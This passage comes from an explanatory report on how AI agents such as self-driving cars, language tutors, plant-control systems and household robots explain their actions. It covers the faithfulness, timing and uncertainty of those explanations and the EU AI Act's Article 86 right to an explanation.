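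Even that simple explanation is less certain than it looks because of how the agent is designed. When a light turns red, the software places an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line, and the agent learns to stop behind it as it would behind a real car. The agent also receives the colour of the light as a separate input. "I am stopping because the light is red" is true of the whole system, since the red light triggers the imaginary vehicle. But the network may be reacting only to the vehicle, in which case the car would probably drive through the red light if the software that places the vehicle failed. An accident investigator would need to know this, even though a passenger does not.

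### Teaching, industry and homes

AI language tutors choose which mistakes to correct and how to explain them. Because the explanations are about the learner's mistakes, accuracy about the language matters more than accuracy about the tutor's network. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) discusses how such explanations can fail. A learner who uses the wrong past form of a verb may not know the form, or may have misunderstood the context. A tutor that misidentifies the cause can reinforce the misunderstanding while sounding helpful, and the learner is poorly placed to notice.

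The paper reports patterns from a preliminary evaluation of language models and does not measure effects on learners. Its benchmark covers only single replies, but a bad explanation may do most of its harm over many lessons. These tutors differ from an agent that explains its own policy, but an agent trained to choose exercises would raise the same problem for anyone who learned from the reasons it gave.

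In industry and energy, the reader is usually a plant operator or engineer, who may know the machinery well but nothing about machine learning. Festor and colleagues cite DeepThermal, which uses reinforcement learning to improve combustion in power stations. If such an agent raised the air supply and gave a false reason, an operator might adjust the wrong part of the process, wasting fuel or damaging equipment. TalkToAgent's test with pumps and water tanks showed that a system can answer an engineer's questions by running simulations, but no operators took part in the test.

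A household robot would have to explain itself to people with no shared training, including children and visitors. A false explanation would often be harmless, such as a wrong reason for leaving a cup on the table. It would matter if the real reason was that the robot hadn't seen the cup, because the owner might then trust it near a hot pan. The short robot studies by Cruz et al. and Ehsan et al. can't show whether a family would still read the explanations after a month, or whether the explanations would help them prevent an accident.

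### The EU's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a legal right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision it based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

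The right covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. It excludes critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, which is also on the list. Medical devices and cars generally count as high-risk under a separate part of the Act, for regulated products. A student who failed an exam graded by AI would therefore have a much clearer claim than a patient whose doctor followed a sepsis recommendation or a passenger whose car braked. The patient and the passenger would usually have to rely on other laws.

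Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement does not obviously extend to it. Even so, the right may be hard to use before December 2027. It depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the postponed duties include keeping logs and telling organisations how to interpret a system's output. Without those logs and that guidance, an organisation may lack the information to give a truthful explanation.

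A fluent but unfaithful explanation would be clear but probably not meaningful. The Act's preamble states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which a false reason can't do. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of data protection law in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a 2025 case about an automated credit check. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

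However, Article 86 sets no test of faithfulness, so an organisation could send out plausible but false explanations for years before anyone found out. An honest organisation can also do something easier than explaining a neural network, which is to state what information the system used, what it recommended and how much weight a member of staff gave the recommendation. These statements can be checked against records.

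### Length, timing, uncertainty and silence

Passengers have only seconds to take in an explanation, whereas a student contesting a grade can study several pages. Kaufman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people drove more safely when the car told them both what it was doing and why, but preferred to hear only why, so a designer who relied on ratings alone would choose the less safe message.

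Festor and colleagues had doctors choose a dose before they saw the AI's advice, which probably protects the doctors' own judgement. But in their 2026 study, Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that advice often fails to influence experts because it arrives after they have made up their minds. For a drug with a large risk of overdose, it seems better to have doctors decide first, even if the advice then influences them less. In a car, an explanation is most useful before a planned manoeuvre, since it tells the passenger what to expect. After emergency braking, the explanation can wait until the car has stopped.

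*When2Talk* cites evidence that communicating uncertainty helps people judge what a vehicle can do. Doctors need to know what kind of uncertainty they face. Sivaraman and colleagues found in 2023 that the AI Clinician often gave several treatments similar values. A doctor told "The system rates these two treatments almost equally" can choose between them, while one told "Few past patients received this treatment" knows that the estimate itself may be poor. A single confidence percentage would not distinguish these cases.

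Sometimes it is best to give no explanation. A tutor can point out that a paragraph contains three errors and let the learner find them, as Knight and colleagues suggest. A car can announce an action without giving an untested reason. The study by Kaufman and colleagues can't show whether passengers would prefer this to a wrong reason, because every video included an explanation.

The car designed by Braoui and colleagues explains itself only when it delays or overrides a request, so passengers don't hear a comment at every junction. This suits passengers who can see the road, but a blind passenger would also need to be told why the car has stopped at a red light.
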